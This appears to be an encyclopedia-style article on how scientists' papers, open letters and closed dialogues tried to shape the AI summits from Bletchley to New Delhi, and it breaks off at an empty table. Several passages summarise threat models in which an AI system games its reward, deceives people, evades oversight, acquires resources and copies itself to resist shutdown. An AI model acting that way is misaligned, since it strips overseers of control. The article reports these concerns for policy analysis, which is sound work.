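# Scientists' statements, reports and conferences at the international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

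## The AI summits and how their texts are made

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva will host the next in June 2027. The summits have no underlying treaty or permanent organisation. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with company executives and invited experts. Each summit so far has ended with an outcome statement, which governments endorse but which is not legally binding.

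Scientists have tried to influence the summits by publishing papers and open letters just before the leaders arrived, writing a report that governments commissioned, organising conferences in the host city and taking posts in the host's own team. Some warn of catastrophe from the most capable systems, some defend open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and some think the debate about superhuman AI is hype. Whether a letter deserves credit for a declaration that came out in the same week depends largely on when officials wrote the declaration, which tends to be earlier than an outsider would guess.

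### The summits so far

Rishi Sunak's government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the time that could do a wide variety of tasks. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) highlighted the signatories' warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, the participating countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. This report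 became the International AI Safety Report.

The UK had announced only a "mini virtual summit" as the next step, but it and South Korea held a two-day summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with a meeting of ministers and a video call among a smaller group of leaders. The agenda now covered AI's opportunities as well as its risks. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a briefing from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) regard the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the key outcome. In these, developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, promised to present risk-management frameworks by the Paris summit. Laura Caroli of CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts 11 signatories for Seoul and 29 for Bletchley in *France's AI Action Summit*. The lower number probably reflects the leaders' call, since Velasco and colleagues say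 the ministers' meeting had the same participants as Bletchley.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and made it much bigger. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom, signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. France also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

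India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 and had seven pillars, or "chakras", including skills, energy efficiency and AI in science. TIME judged that it was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and reported that China was almost absent. China still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gives a total of 88 endorsing countries and international organisations, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives the later figure of 91.

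Switzerland will host the next summit. President Guy Parmelin made the offer official in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). The dates are 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

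### How an outcome statement comes about

The host has most of the power: it chooses the topics, decides whom to invite and has the last word on what the summit should deliver. Velasco and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, write that each summit's focus has largely followed the host country's national priorities. They see a benefit in this, because a government works hard for a result when it has set the agenda itself. The drawback is that subjects shift from one meeting to the next and unfinished business can be dropped. The bargaining is done by "sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of state or government who prepare the summit. The host's sherpas use the event's visibility to get commitments from the others.

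The UK published its five objectives for the Bletchley summit on 4 September 2023, eight weeks ahead. It published the Declaration on the first day of the summit, while the roundtables were still going on, so nothing experts said in them can have shaped it. Their remarks could still influence the chair's summary, which the UK issued in its own name and which needed no signatures. The summary lists bolder ideas that participants raised, including giving voluntary commitments a legal basis and requiring developers, in some circumstances, to prove that a model is safe before deploying it. None of these ideas committed any government to act. The two kinds of text are easy to confuse, but an idea needs much less agreement to appear in a chair's summary than in a declaration.

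The Paris summit has the fullest documentary record because the European Commission needed the member states' permission to endorse the summit's statement on the EU's behalf. France described its preparations in the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024). The Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) and *End of written procedure* (2025) record the later steps.

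| Date | Step towards the Paris statement |
|---|---|
| From June 2024 | International groups drawn from several sectors suggest deliverables under France's five headings |
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission tells member states that it intends to take part and to endorse the summit's statements |
| 26 November 2024 | Member states receive France's programme, with a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February already in it |
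| 2 December 2024 | The Council authorises the Commission to negotiate |
| 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | Member states discuss drafts and can send written comments |
| 4 February 2025 | The Commission submits the final version, revised after those comments |
| 5 and 6 February 2025 | Member states vote in writing; all have approved by 19:09 on the 6th |
| 10 and 11 February 2025 | The summit takes place |

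The EU had therefore approved the text four days before the summit opened. The Council's secretariat circulated the text again on 7 February, with a minor change to the title, in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025).

Governments that didn't need 27 capitals to agree could keep negotiating for longer than the EU, and France could in principle have reopened a sentence on the last night. But a substantive change after 6 February would presumably have sent the Commission back to the member states, which gave France, as host, a good reason to leave the text alone. Governments with late objections could register them in other ways. Italy voted in favour but attached a note reserving its position on a planned public-interest AI platform because the plan lacked detail. The UK and the US did not sign.

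The New Delhi declaration followed a similar schedule. On 10 February 2026, EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which left the number of endorsing countries blank. The version for the Commission to endorse, the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), followed on 13 February. The leaders' day was 19 February.

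DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became a "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations, and that the final declaration omits the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's address. The draft of 10 February already has the new name and doesn't contain "inclusivity" either. If DGA Group's account is right, "safety" was dropped from the name at least nine days before the leaders met. The draft also uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about three pages, which reflects the need for a text that dozens of governments could accept.

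India still published its declaration late. Observers expected it on Friday 20 February, but it came out on Saturday evening, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* attributes the delay to the organisers wanting more signatures. On the Friday, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", but the US government signed the declaration.

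### What this means for timing

A paper published the day before a summit can be covered in newspapers and discussed at side events and in the corridors, but it can hardly influence the statement. For the Paris summit, a scientist who wanted to change a sentence in the statement had until about the end of January and needed a government willing to propose the amendment. Changing the agenda required starting much earlier, because the working groups began in June 2024, and by late November the five headings were fixed and France was naming its three likely main deliverables.

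Officials know about a commissioned report long before it is published. Governments agreed to Bengio's report in November 2023, fifteen months before the Paris summit, so every later host knew it was coming and could give it a place in the programme. The participating countries also had seats on the panel advising its writers. The full report came out only about a week before the Paris summit. That would have been too late to affect the drafting much if officials had first heard of it then, but governments had asked for the report and had been following the work.

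The 2027 Geneva summit is an example of the early stage, when the agenda is still open. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in August, ten months before the summit, sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It also announces the appointment of the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as the government's delegate for the summit. In early October the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, was "currently refining the thematic focus", as quoted in The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Members of parliament from every group in the lower house have demanded that the programme focus on extreme risks and that the summit aim for verifiable results, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur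 du sommet sur l'IA*. The Green politician Gerhard Andrey, who is one of them and so not a neutral source, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government now recommends accepting their motion.

### Telling influence from coincidence

In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Haas expected governments to turn to them when an issue is complex and uncertain. AI researchers as a whole don't fit this description, because they disagree about what the main dangers are and whether some of them exist. They may instead form several smaller communities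 that compete for the same officials' attention.

Four tests help to judge what any of them achieved at a summit.

1. Did the intervention come early enough? For the wording, this means while drafts were still going round, and for the agenda it means months before that. A late paper can fail here and still do well in the press.
2. Does its wording or its demand reappear in the outcome? An unusual phrase or a precise request is better evidence than a general worry, which officials could have picked up anywhere.
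3. Did its authors have access to the people who drafted? A government commission, a place on an advisory panel or a post in the host's team would count. An invitation to the event itself counts for little, because by then the drafting is over.
4. Would the outcome have been likely without it? This is the hardest to answer, and it undoes many claims that survive the other three. The UK had put the risks of frontier AI first among its objectives by early September 2023, so a letter in October asking for exactly that would have got its wish without having caused anything.

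Velasco and colleagues tried to influence the summit series with a briefing in early 2025, too late for Paris but a year before New Delhi. Their workshop had given them access to past summit organisers. The briefing mainly recommended that the series keep its core focus on governing the most capable systems and handle everything else in a separate track. India did not follow this recommendation and chose seven broad pillars instead.

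Some of its smaller proposals look more successful. Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to settle on hosts two years in advance, and the previous, current and next hosts to work together. By February 2026 the host for 2028 was public and Parmelin was looking forward to working with the Emirates, and he has since promised continuity with India. This closely matches the proposals, but the Swiss might well have done the same without the briefing. The UK had already announced the next two hosts at Bletchley in 2023, and the G20 has long used a "troika" of past, present and future chairs, which Velasco and colleagues cite as a model.

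## "Managing extreme AI risks": one paper released before two summits

A group of well-known AI researchers and social scientists released two versions of a short consensus paper, each just before a summit. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned of large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, and asked companies and governments for specific measures. It came out on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023). Their peer-reviewed version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit.

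The October release already contained most of the paper's demands. It came too late for Bletchley's agenda but nearly seven months before Seoul, so Seoul is the better place to look for an effect.

### From the October draft to *Science*

The authors shortened the paper from seven pages, including references, in the October version to four printed pages in *Science*, but they asked for more. Four demands stayed nearly the same: at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, legal liability for foreseeable harm, government readiness to license the most dangerous systems, and if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specified safety measure if its model shows a specified dangerous capability.

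The main additions are rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and safety cases. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. The authors also made some of their older demands stricter. In October they wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, but by May they wanted external auditors to work on site from the start of a model's development, with a full view of its inner workings and permission to fine-tune it. They now wanted governments to be ready to stop the deployment of exceptionally capable systems as well as their development, and to limit such systems' autonomy in key social roles. Bengio and colleagues had released a policy supplement with the October paper, so officials may have seen some of these ideas before May.

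Their tone towards governments softened a little. In October they had written that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for medicines, finance or nuclear energy. In *Science* they credited China, the United States, the EU and the UK with "important initial steps", but judged that the plans still fell far short.

Oxford's repository record for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) gives 9 September 2023 as the date of acceptance, which looks wrong. It would mean that *Science* accepted the paper six weeks before the authors released the draft, then held it for eight months until a summit. But the October draft cites a web page that its authors visited on 16 October 2023. The later reference list includes the Bletchley Declaration, research from April 2024 and a web page last visited on 1 May 2024, so the authors were evidently still revising a few weeks before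 publication. The September date could be a typing error or belong to some earlier step, but the record has no separate submission date to check it against.

The timing of the release looks deliberate. The article went online on Monday 20 May, before the summit, although the printed issue of *Science* is dated Friday 24 May, after it ended.

### Who signed it

The October version had 24 authors, and the computer scientist Trevor Darrell joined for the second, bringing the total to 25. The list opens with three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science: Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, China's first laureate, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It also includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and specialists in computer security, machine vision and reinforcement learning. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize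 in economics, signed both versions and died shortly before the second came out. Other authors from outside computer science include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

Four of the authors worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. This made it harder to dismiss the paper as the worry of one country or one profession. It also made the paper's request for international agreements to restrain a race more credible, because scholars from both of the leading AI powers were making it. Some of the Chinese and Western authors had met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. A reader who recommended the *Science* article on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wrote that its "very respectable cast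 of authors" would affect how policymakers interpreted it, whether or not it made the claims more likely to be true.

The word "consensus" describes only agreement among the 25 people who chose to sign, and they concede in the abstract that researchers don't agree on how to manage extreme risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and rejects their view of the danger, is not among the authors.

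Tsinghua University republished the article in full with a Chinese translation and introduced it as the work of three Turing laureates and its own professors. The translation is looser than the English text printed above it, and its demands are milder. The translators left whistleblower protection and incident reporting out of the list of what regulators should require, and they translated "license" with a verb closer to "manage". They also condensed other passages, so their reasons may not have been political.

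### The press campaign

The universities presented the article as a message to the summit. The University of Oxford announced in its release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, that 25 leading scientists thought governments had done too little in the six months since the Bletchley summit. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, wanted leaders to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Russell complained that "there are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." The release also compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

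In Canada, the Vector Institute followed on 21 May with *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). Five of the paper's authors belonged to the institute, and its president, Tony Gaffney, promised that their recommendations would be "on the table in South Korea" when he attended the Global AI Forum there. The forum was held alongside the summit, so raising the recommendations there did not make them part of the negotiations.

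The campaign seems to have drawn on a shared set of quotations. In another notice from the University of Oxford, Jan Brauner, one of the two authors who handled press interviews, compares AI with spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet in exactly the words that the main release attributes to Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. The main release is also more alarming than the article. "Managing extreme AI risks" says in *Science* that unchecked AI development "could" end in a large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, while the press office wrote of "a very real chance" that it could.

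Both releases called the Seoul meeting an "AI Safety Summit", but the hosts had dropped "safety" from the name, and the event was broader than the releases implied. According to the official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders' session was about moving "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", though some participants were to report on how they had kept their Bletchley promises, including on model safety.

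### The argument

In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues begin their case with the pace of progress. According to them, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while AI chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. The paper doesn't multiply these figures, but if the trends are independent, effective training power was growing roughly tenfold each year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). Technology companies also had enough cash to make the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, which would pay for another four to six years of growth if investment kept tripling each year.

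"Managing extreme AI risks" argues that there is no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at human level, and notes that AI already beats people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. These are narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about general ability. But the paper's argument requires only that AI systems which outperform humans in many critical domains might arrive "within this decade or the next", and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

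"Managing extreme AI risks" then describes the risks. Some, such as large-scale crime, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance, require only people with bad intentions and better tools. Loss of control is more disputed. The paper's argument for it starts with companies' work on autonomous systems that can use computers to act in the world and pursue goals. Such a system may end up with harmful goals, either because a malicious person put them there or because training went wrong. The reward signal rarely captures everything the developer intended, so the system may learn to satisfy the signal without doing what the developer wanted. The training data also never cover every situation, so the system may behave well in familiar circumstances and pursue something undesirable in new ones.

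"Managing extreme AI risks" argues that people might not be able to switch off a system like this, because a capable one could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world. It might not need to do any of this if companies, governments and armies voluntarily hand over important roles, because human supervision is slow and expensive and their competitors are doing without it. This second route doesn't require the system to scheme, so a reader who finds the first far-fetched can still take it seriously. The paper doesn't estimate the probability of either.

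From there they turn to research. One set of problems has to do with making AI reliably safe:

- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output
- making them behave predictably in new situations
- understanding how they reach decisions
- reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many groups affected
- dealing with failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of its own reward

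The other set is about governing AI when its safety is uncertain. It covers testing for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a system is inclined to use them, assessing risk in society at large, and defending against misuse.

"Managing extreme AI risks" estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper describes this as comparable to the funding for capabilities, although it would leave up to twice as much for everything else. It doesn't derive the one-third figure. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better can count as either safety work or product development.

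The proposals for governance are more carefully worked out. People disagree about how fast AI will advance, which makes it hard to agree on strict rules now. "Managing extreme AI risks" therefore proposes rules that take effect only when AI reaches specified capabilities. Someone who expects slow progress then has little reason to object, because they would not expect the rules to take effect for years. Safety cases have the same political advantage, because a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe.

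A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can't reliably show that the capability is absent, since a slightly different prompt or further training may bring it out. The authors therefore propose that developers make the case that a powerful model is safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, rather than leaving others to prove that it isn't. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts check the developer's case and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false.

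These two proposals are in tension. An automatic rule needs a reliable signal that AI has reached the milestone, but "Managing extreme AI risks" explains why a model can pass a test and still have the capability being tested for. The rule could therefore fail to trigger when it was needed. The paper recommends large safety margins while tests remain poor. This helps, but wide margins also subject weaker systems to strict rules, which makes the approach less politically appealing.

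"Managing extreme AI risks" calls for governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable AI systems, halt their development, control access to them and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. Until regulation is complete, it calls for companies to publish detailed if-then commitments and let independent experts scrutinise them.

### Present harms and future ones

Critics thought arguments of this kind drew attention away from the damage AI was already doing. Four months before the paper's first version came out, a *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), argued that talk of AI destroying humanity served technology companies and hindered the regulation of existing harms. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) record the objections that singling out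 frontier AI for regulation would centralise power and would focus effort on speculative threats to national security.

Bengio and colleagues replied to this sort of criticism in their October version. They wrote that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination were already evident, and that addressing these and preparing for later dangers was "not a question of either/or". They argued that present and future risks often have similar mechanisms and solutions, so investment in governance would help with both.

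"Managing extreme AI risks" proposes liability, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful both to someone worried about a pandemic and to someone whom an algorithm had unfairly refused a loan. Its proposal to direct the most pressing scrutiny at a few very expensive models and spare small, predictable ones may help the loan applicant less, because a discriminatory credit-scoring system may well be small and predictable. Officials and journalists also have limited attention, and summits have limited time, so a focus on extreme risks may leave less of both for harms like this one.

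The printed *Science* text dropped the reply and added the word "extreme" to the title. It kept social injustice in its list of risks and added bias to its research problems, so the authors hadn't changed their minds. But anyone who first read the argument in May 2024 would have found it easier to make the critics' case.

### What Seoul agreed to

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On the same day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on 22 May. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the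 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts that governments signed.

The companies' promises are the most specific, though all are voluntary. Each company promised to produce a framework by the Paris summit that would define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and set out what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

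| Demand in *Science* | Already in the October version? | What the Seoul texts contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments, detailed and independently scrutinised | Yes | Companies promise thresholds, safety measures and a refusal to proceed in the extreme case; independent scrutiny is optional | Met, except for the scrutiny |
| Mandatory and rigorous risk assessment | Only as access for regulators to test models | Companies promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, voluntarily | Partly met |
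| Expert oversight bodies with far more money and power to act fast | Yes, without the call for far more money | Leaders support creating or expanding AI safety institutes, with no budgets or powers | Partly met |
| On-site, full access for external auditors from the start of development | In a weaker form | Companies will consider outside evaluations "as appropriate"; ministers see a growing role for themselves in promoting them | Partly met |
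| Security against state-level hackers | Yes | Companies promise to invest in protecting unreleased models, with no stated level of protection | Partly met |
| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, registration of models, monitoring of supercomputers | Yes | Leaders name the monitoring of incidents as a possible area of cooperation; nothing on the rest | Mostly absent |
| Rules that trigger automatically at capability milestones | No | Ministers plan to identify thresholds for severe risk but attach no rules to them | Absent |
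| Safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers | No | Companies judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Absent |
| One-third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Yes | Companies promise continued investment, with no figure | Absent |
| Legal liability for foreseeable harm | Yes | Nothing | Absent |
| Licensing, and government power to halt development | Yes | Only the companies' own promise to stop | Absent |
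| Limits on AI autonomy in key social roles | No | Ministers list "meaningful human oversight" as a principle | Absent |

The ministers agreed most closely with the authors about the dangers. They recognised that a model might be able to help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight by circumventing safeguards, deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented the plan for shared thresholds as the first of its kind. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

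China signed neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement. The Chinese authors had helped make the paper look like common ground between rival powers, but the governments at Seoul didn't show the same agreement. The companies came a little closer, since the sixteen included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

### Whether the paper caused any of it

The strongest match in the table also has the most obvious alternative explanation. Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul commitments were inspired by frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The commitments might therefore have looked the same even if Bengio and colleagues had persuaded nobody. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the October version of the paper. The policy already tied safety measures to a model's capabilities and included a promise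 to pause if the measures weren't ready. OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's a few days before the Seoul summit. The UK government acknowledged that some companies already had frameworks when it announced that companies would publish them "where they have not done so already".

The ministers' wording is no better as evidence. Their statement uses the rather unusual phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", while the *Science* paper uses "autonomous self-replication". The ministers' phrase comes from researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities, including Megan Kinniment and colleagues, who used it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Officials probably picked it up from evaluators, perhaps through the new safety institutes.

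Several authors had access to officials that could have let them influence an official text. David Krueger had been a research director at the UK's AI taskforce in 2023, and Bengio was chairing the scientific report that governments had commissioned, whose interim version came out in time for Seoul. Either could have argued for the paper's ideas with officials long before May 2024. But their access came from their government work and didn't depend on the paper.

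The Seoul summit achieved the most where companies could act on their own, and almost nothing where a parliament would have to pass a law. This pattern has little to do with the paper, because summits that produce voluntary texts tend to turn out this way whoever lobbies them. The paper's two main additions of May 2024, automatic rules and safety cases, also came too late for the Seoul texts.

The October version may have had a more diffuse effect. It gave officials an endorsement of if-then commitments from scientists who mostly didn't work for the companies concerned, which could have made it easier to ask sixteen firms for commitments of a kind that three of them had invented. This is plausible, but no document on record from the Seoul negotiations confirms it.

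### The demands in 2026

Bengio and colleagues had recommended if-then commitments only as a stopgap until regulation was complete. By 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit, more organisations had joined the original sixteen signatories to such commitments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the first companies to build such a policy, weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Under the Seoul text, the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they explain their reasons in public. Both versions of the paper had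 warned that without enforced standards companies might cut corners on safety to gain a competitive edge.

Legislators have taken up some of the other demands. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. At the time of the Seoul summit, all of these measures were absent or voluntary. Illinois followed with an audit law in July 2026. An audit duty is a step towards what "Managing extreme AI risks" called for, but it is enough only if auditors can also inspect the model's inner workings and fine-tune it during development.

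The nearest thing to an automatic rule is in the EU's AI Act. As Ritchie and colleagues explain, the Act initially defined models with "systemic risk" as those whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A developer whose model exceeds that threshold takes on additional duties without any new decision by legislators. Computation is much easier to measure than capability, so the rule doesn't depend on unreliable tests. But computation is also a cruder guide to danger, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less of it. The Act was essentially settled before the *Science* article appeared, so it was not a result of the article.

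Developers now discuss safety cases in their own documents, and OpenAI published a text on them in September 2026. But "Managing extreme AI risks" called for governments to require safety cases, check them and punish false claims, which a company can't impose on itself.

Public oversight bodies have grown unevenly. The UK put £100 million into its AI Safety Institute, far more than the EU or the United States gave theirs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised how quickly the institute tested his company's models, but it has no power to stop a release. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history in 2025.

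Governments have made the least progress on the demands that would cost developers most. Neither the EU nor the Californian law requires developers to get a licence to build a frontier model or to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety. The EU's Act gives the European Commission part of the halting power that the authors asked for, by letting it restrict a general-purpose model offered in Europe or withdraw it from the market. The authors also wanted governments to be able to stop a model during development.

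## Statements from scientists' closed meetings and from national academies

Some of the scientists behind the risk paper also organized the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of closed meetings. There have been five since October 2023. At each one, the organizers and a small group of invited colleagues met for a few days and signed a statement. Only the first meeting's statement was released for an AI summit.

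Diplomats call this format track II, meaning unofficial talks between people who have expertise and connections but no authority to negotiate for a government. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research about track II to advise organisers of such meetings, which it describes as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Fynn Heide had signed the first dialogue's statement and handled its press enquiries, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series.

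### Ditchley Park, on the eve of Bletchley

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18 to 20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Bengio and Yao convened it with Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the resulting statement in English and Chinese on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). One stated aim of the meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes".

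Nineteen people signed. Besides Yao and Zhang, the signatories from Chinese institutions were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Sana Khareghani had previously run the UK government's Office for AI. The list also includes a doctoral student and some of the organisers, so "prominent scientists" doesn't accurately describe everyone who signed.

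The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and they wanted:

- mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives
- government monitoring of large data centres and tracking of AI incidents
- independent audits of frontier developers' security and of their models' safety
- red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, and of all its copies
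- proof from developers, during training and before deployment, that their most advanced systems will not cross these lines
- at least a third of AI research budgets for safety, which the risk paper had also demanded

The shutdown demand is the most radical. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a government that took the demand literally would have to stop developers from releasing the weights of any model that might later need to be shut down. On the same day, other researchers published an open letter defending openness in AI.

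The Chinese text is firmer than the English one in two places. AI "will" pose an existential risk in the Chinese version but "may" in the English, and developers must obtain regulators' approval in the Chinese version but demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction" in the English. The Chinese signatories evidently didn't need milder language to sign a text, although Tsinghua's later translation of the *Science* article did soften the demands.

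Their signatures mattered because British politicians were arguing about whether China should attend the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, the former prime minister, had written to Rishi Sunak urging him to reconsider the invitation. On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted, but he was still waiting to see whether it would come, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). The joint statement gave Sunak's side some evidence that well-placed Chinese scientists worried about the same dangers as the British hosts. It can't have won China the invitation, because it came out five days after Beijing had accepted. A Chinese vice-minister did attend, and China agreed to work with the US and the EU on managing AI risks, according to a Reuters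 report in the South China Morning Post.

Some press coverage confused the scientists' statement with the summit. Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry* reported that Chinese scientists at the summit had called for an international regulatory body, and quoted Yao on working together "as a global community". The same quotation appears in the Ditchley press release, so Newsweek was almost certainly describing the Ditchley statement. But the statement's signatories had asked only for "an international coordination process", which is much less than a regulatory body.

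The Bletchley Declaration, which IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) reprinted, covers some of the same concerns. Governments recognised the dangers of deliberate misuse and of unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They didn't adopt registration, red lines or a spending target. The closest match to the scientists' proposals is the governments' promise to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, since the scientists had called for a global network of research and governance institutions. But the UK had already listed collaboration on safety research among its objectives in early September, six weeks before the Ditchley meeting.

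### The Beijing red lines

The scientists had asked for red lines at Ditchley without defining any. They defined some at the second dialogue, which the Safe AI Forum organised with the Beijing Academy of AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five and describes the list as open to additions. The statement doesn't mention a summit, but it came out ten weeks before the Seoul summit, early enough to influence the wording there.

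| Red line | What it would rule out | Closest wording in a summit text |
|---|---|---|
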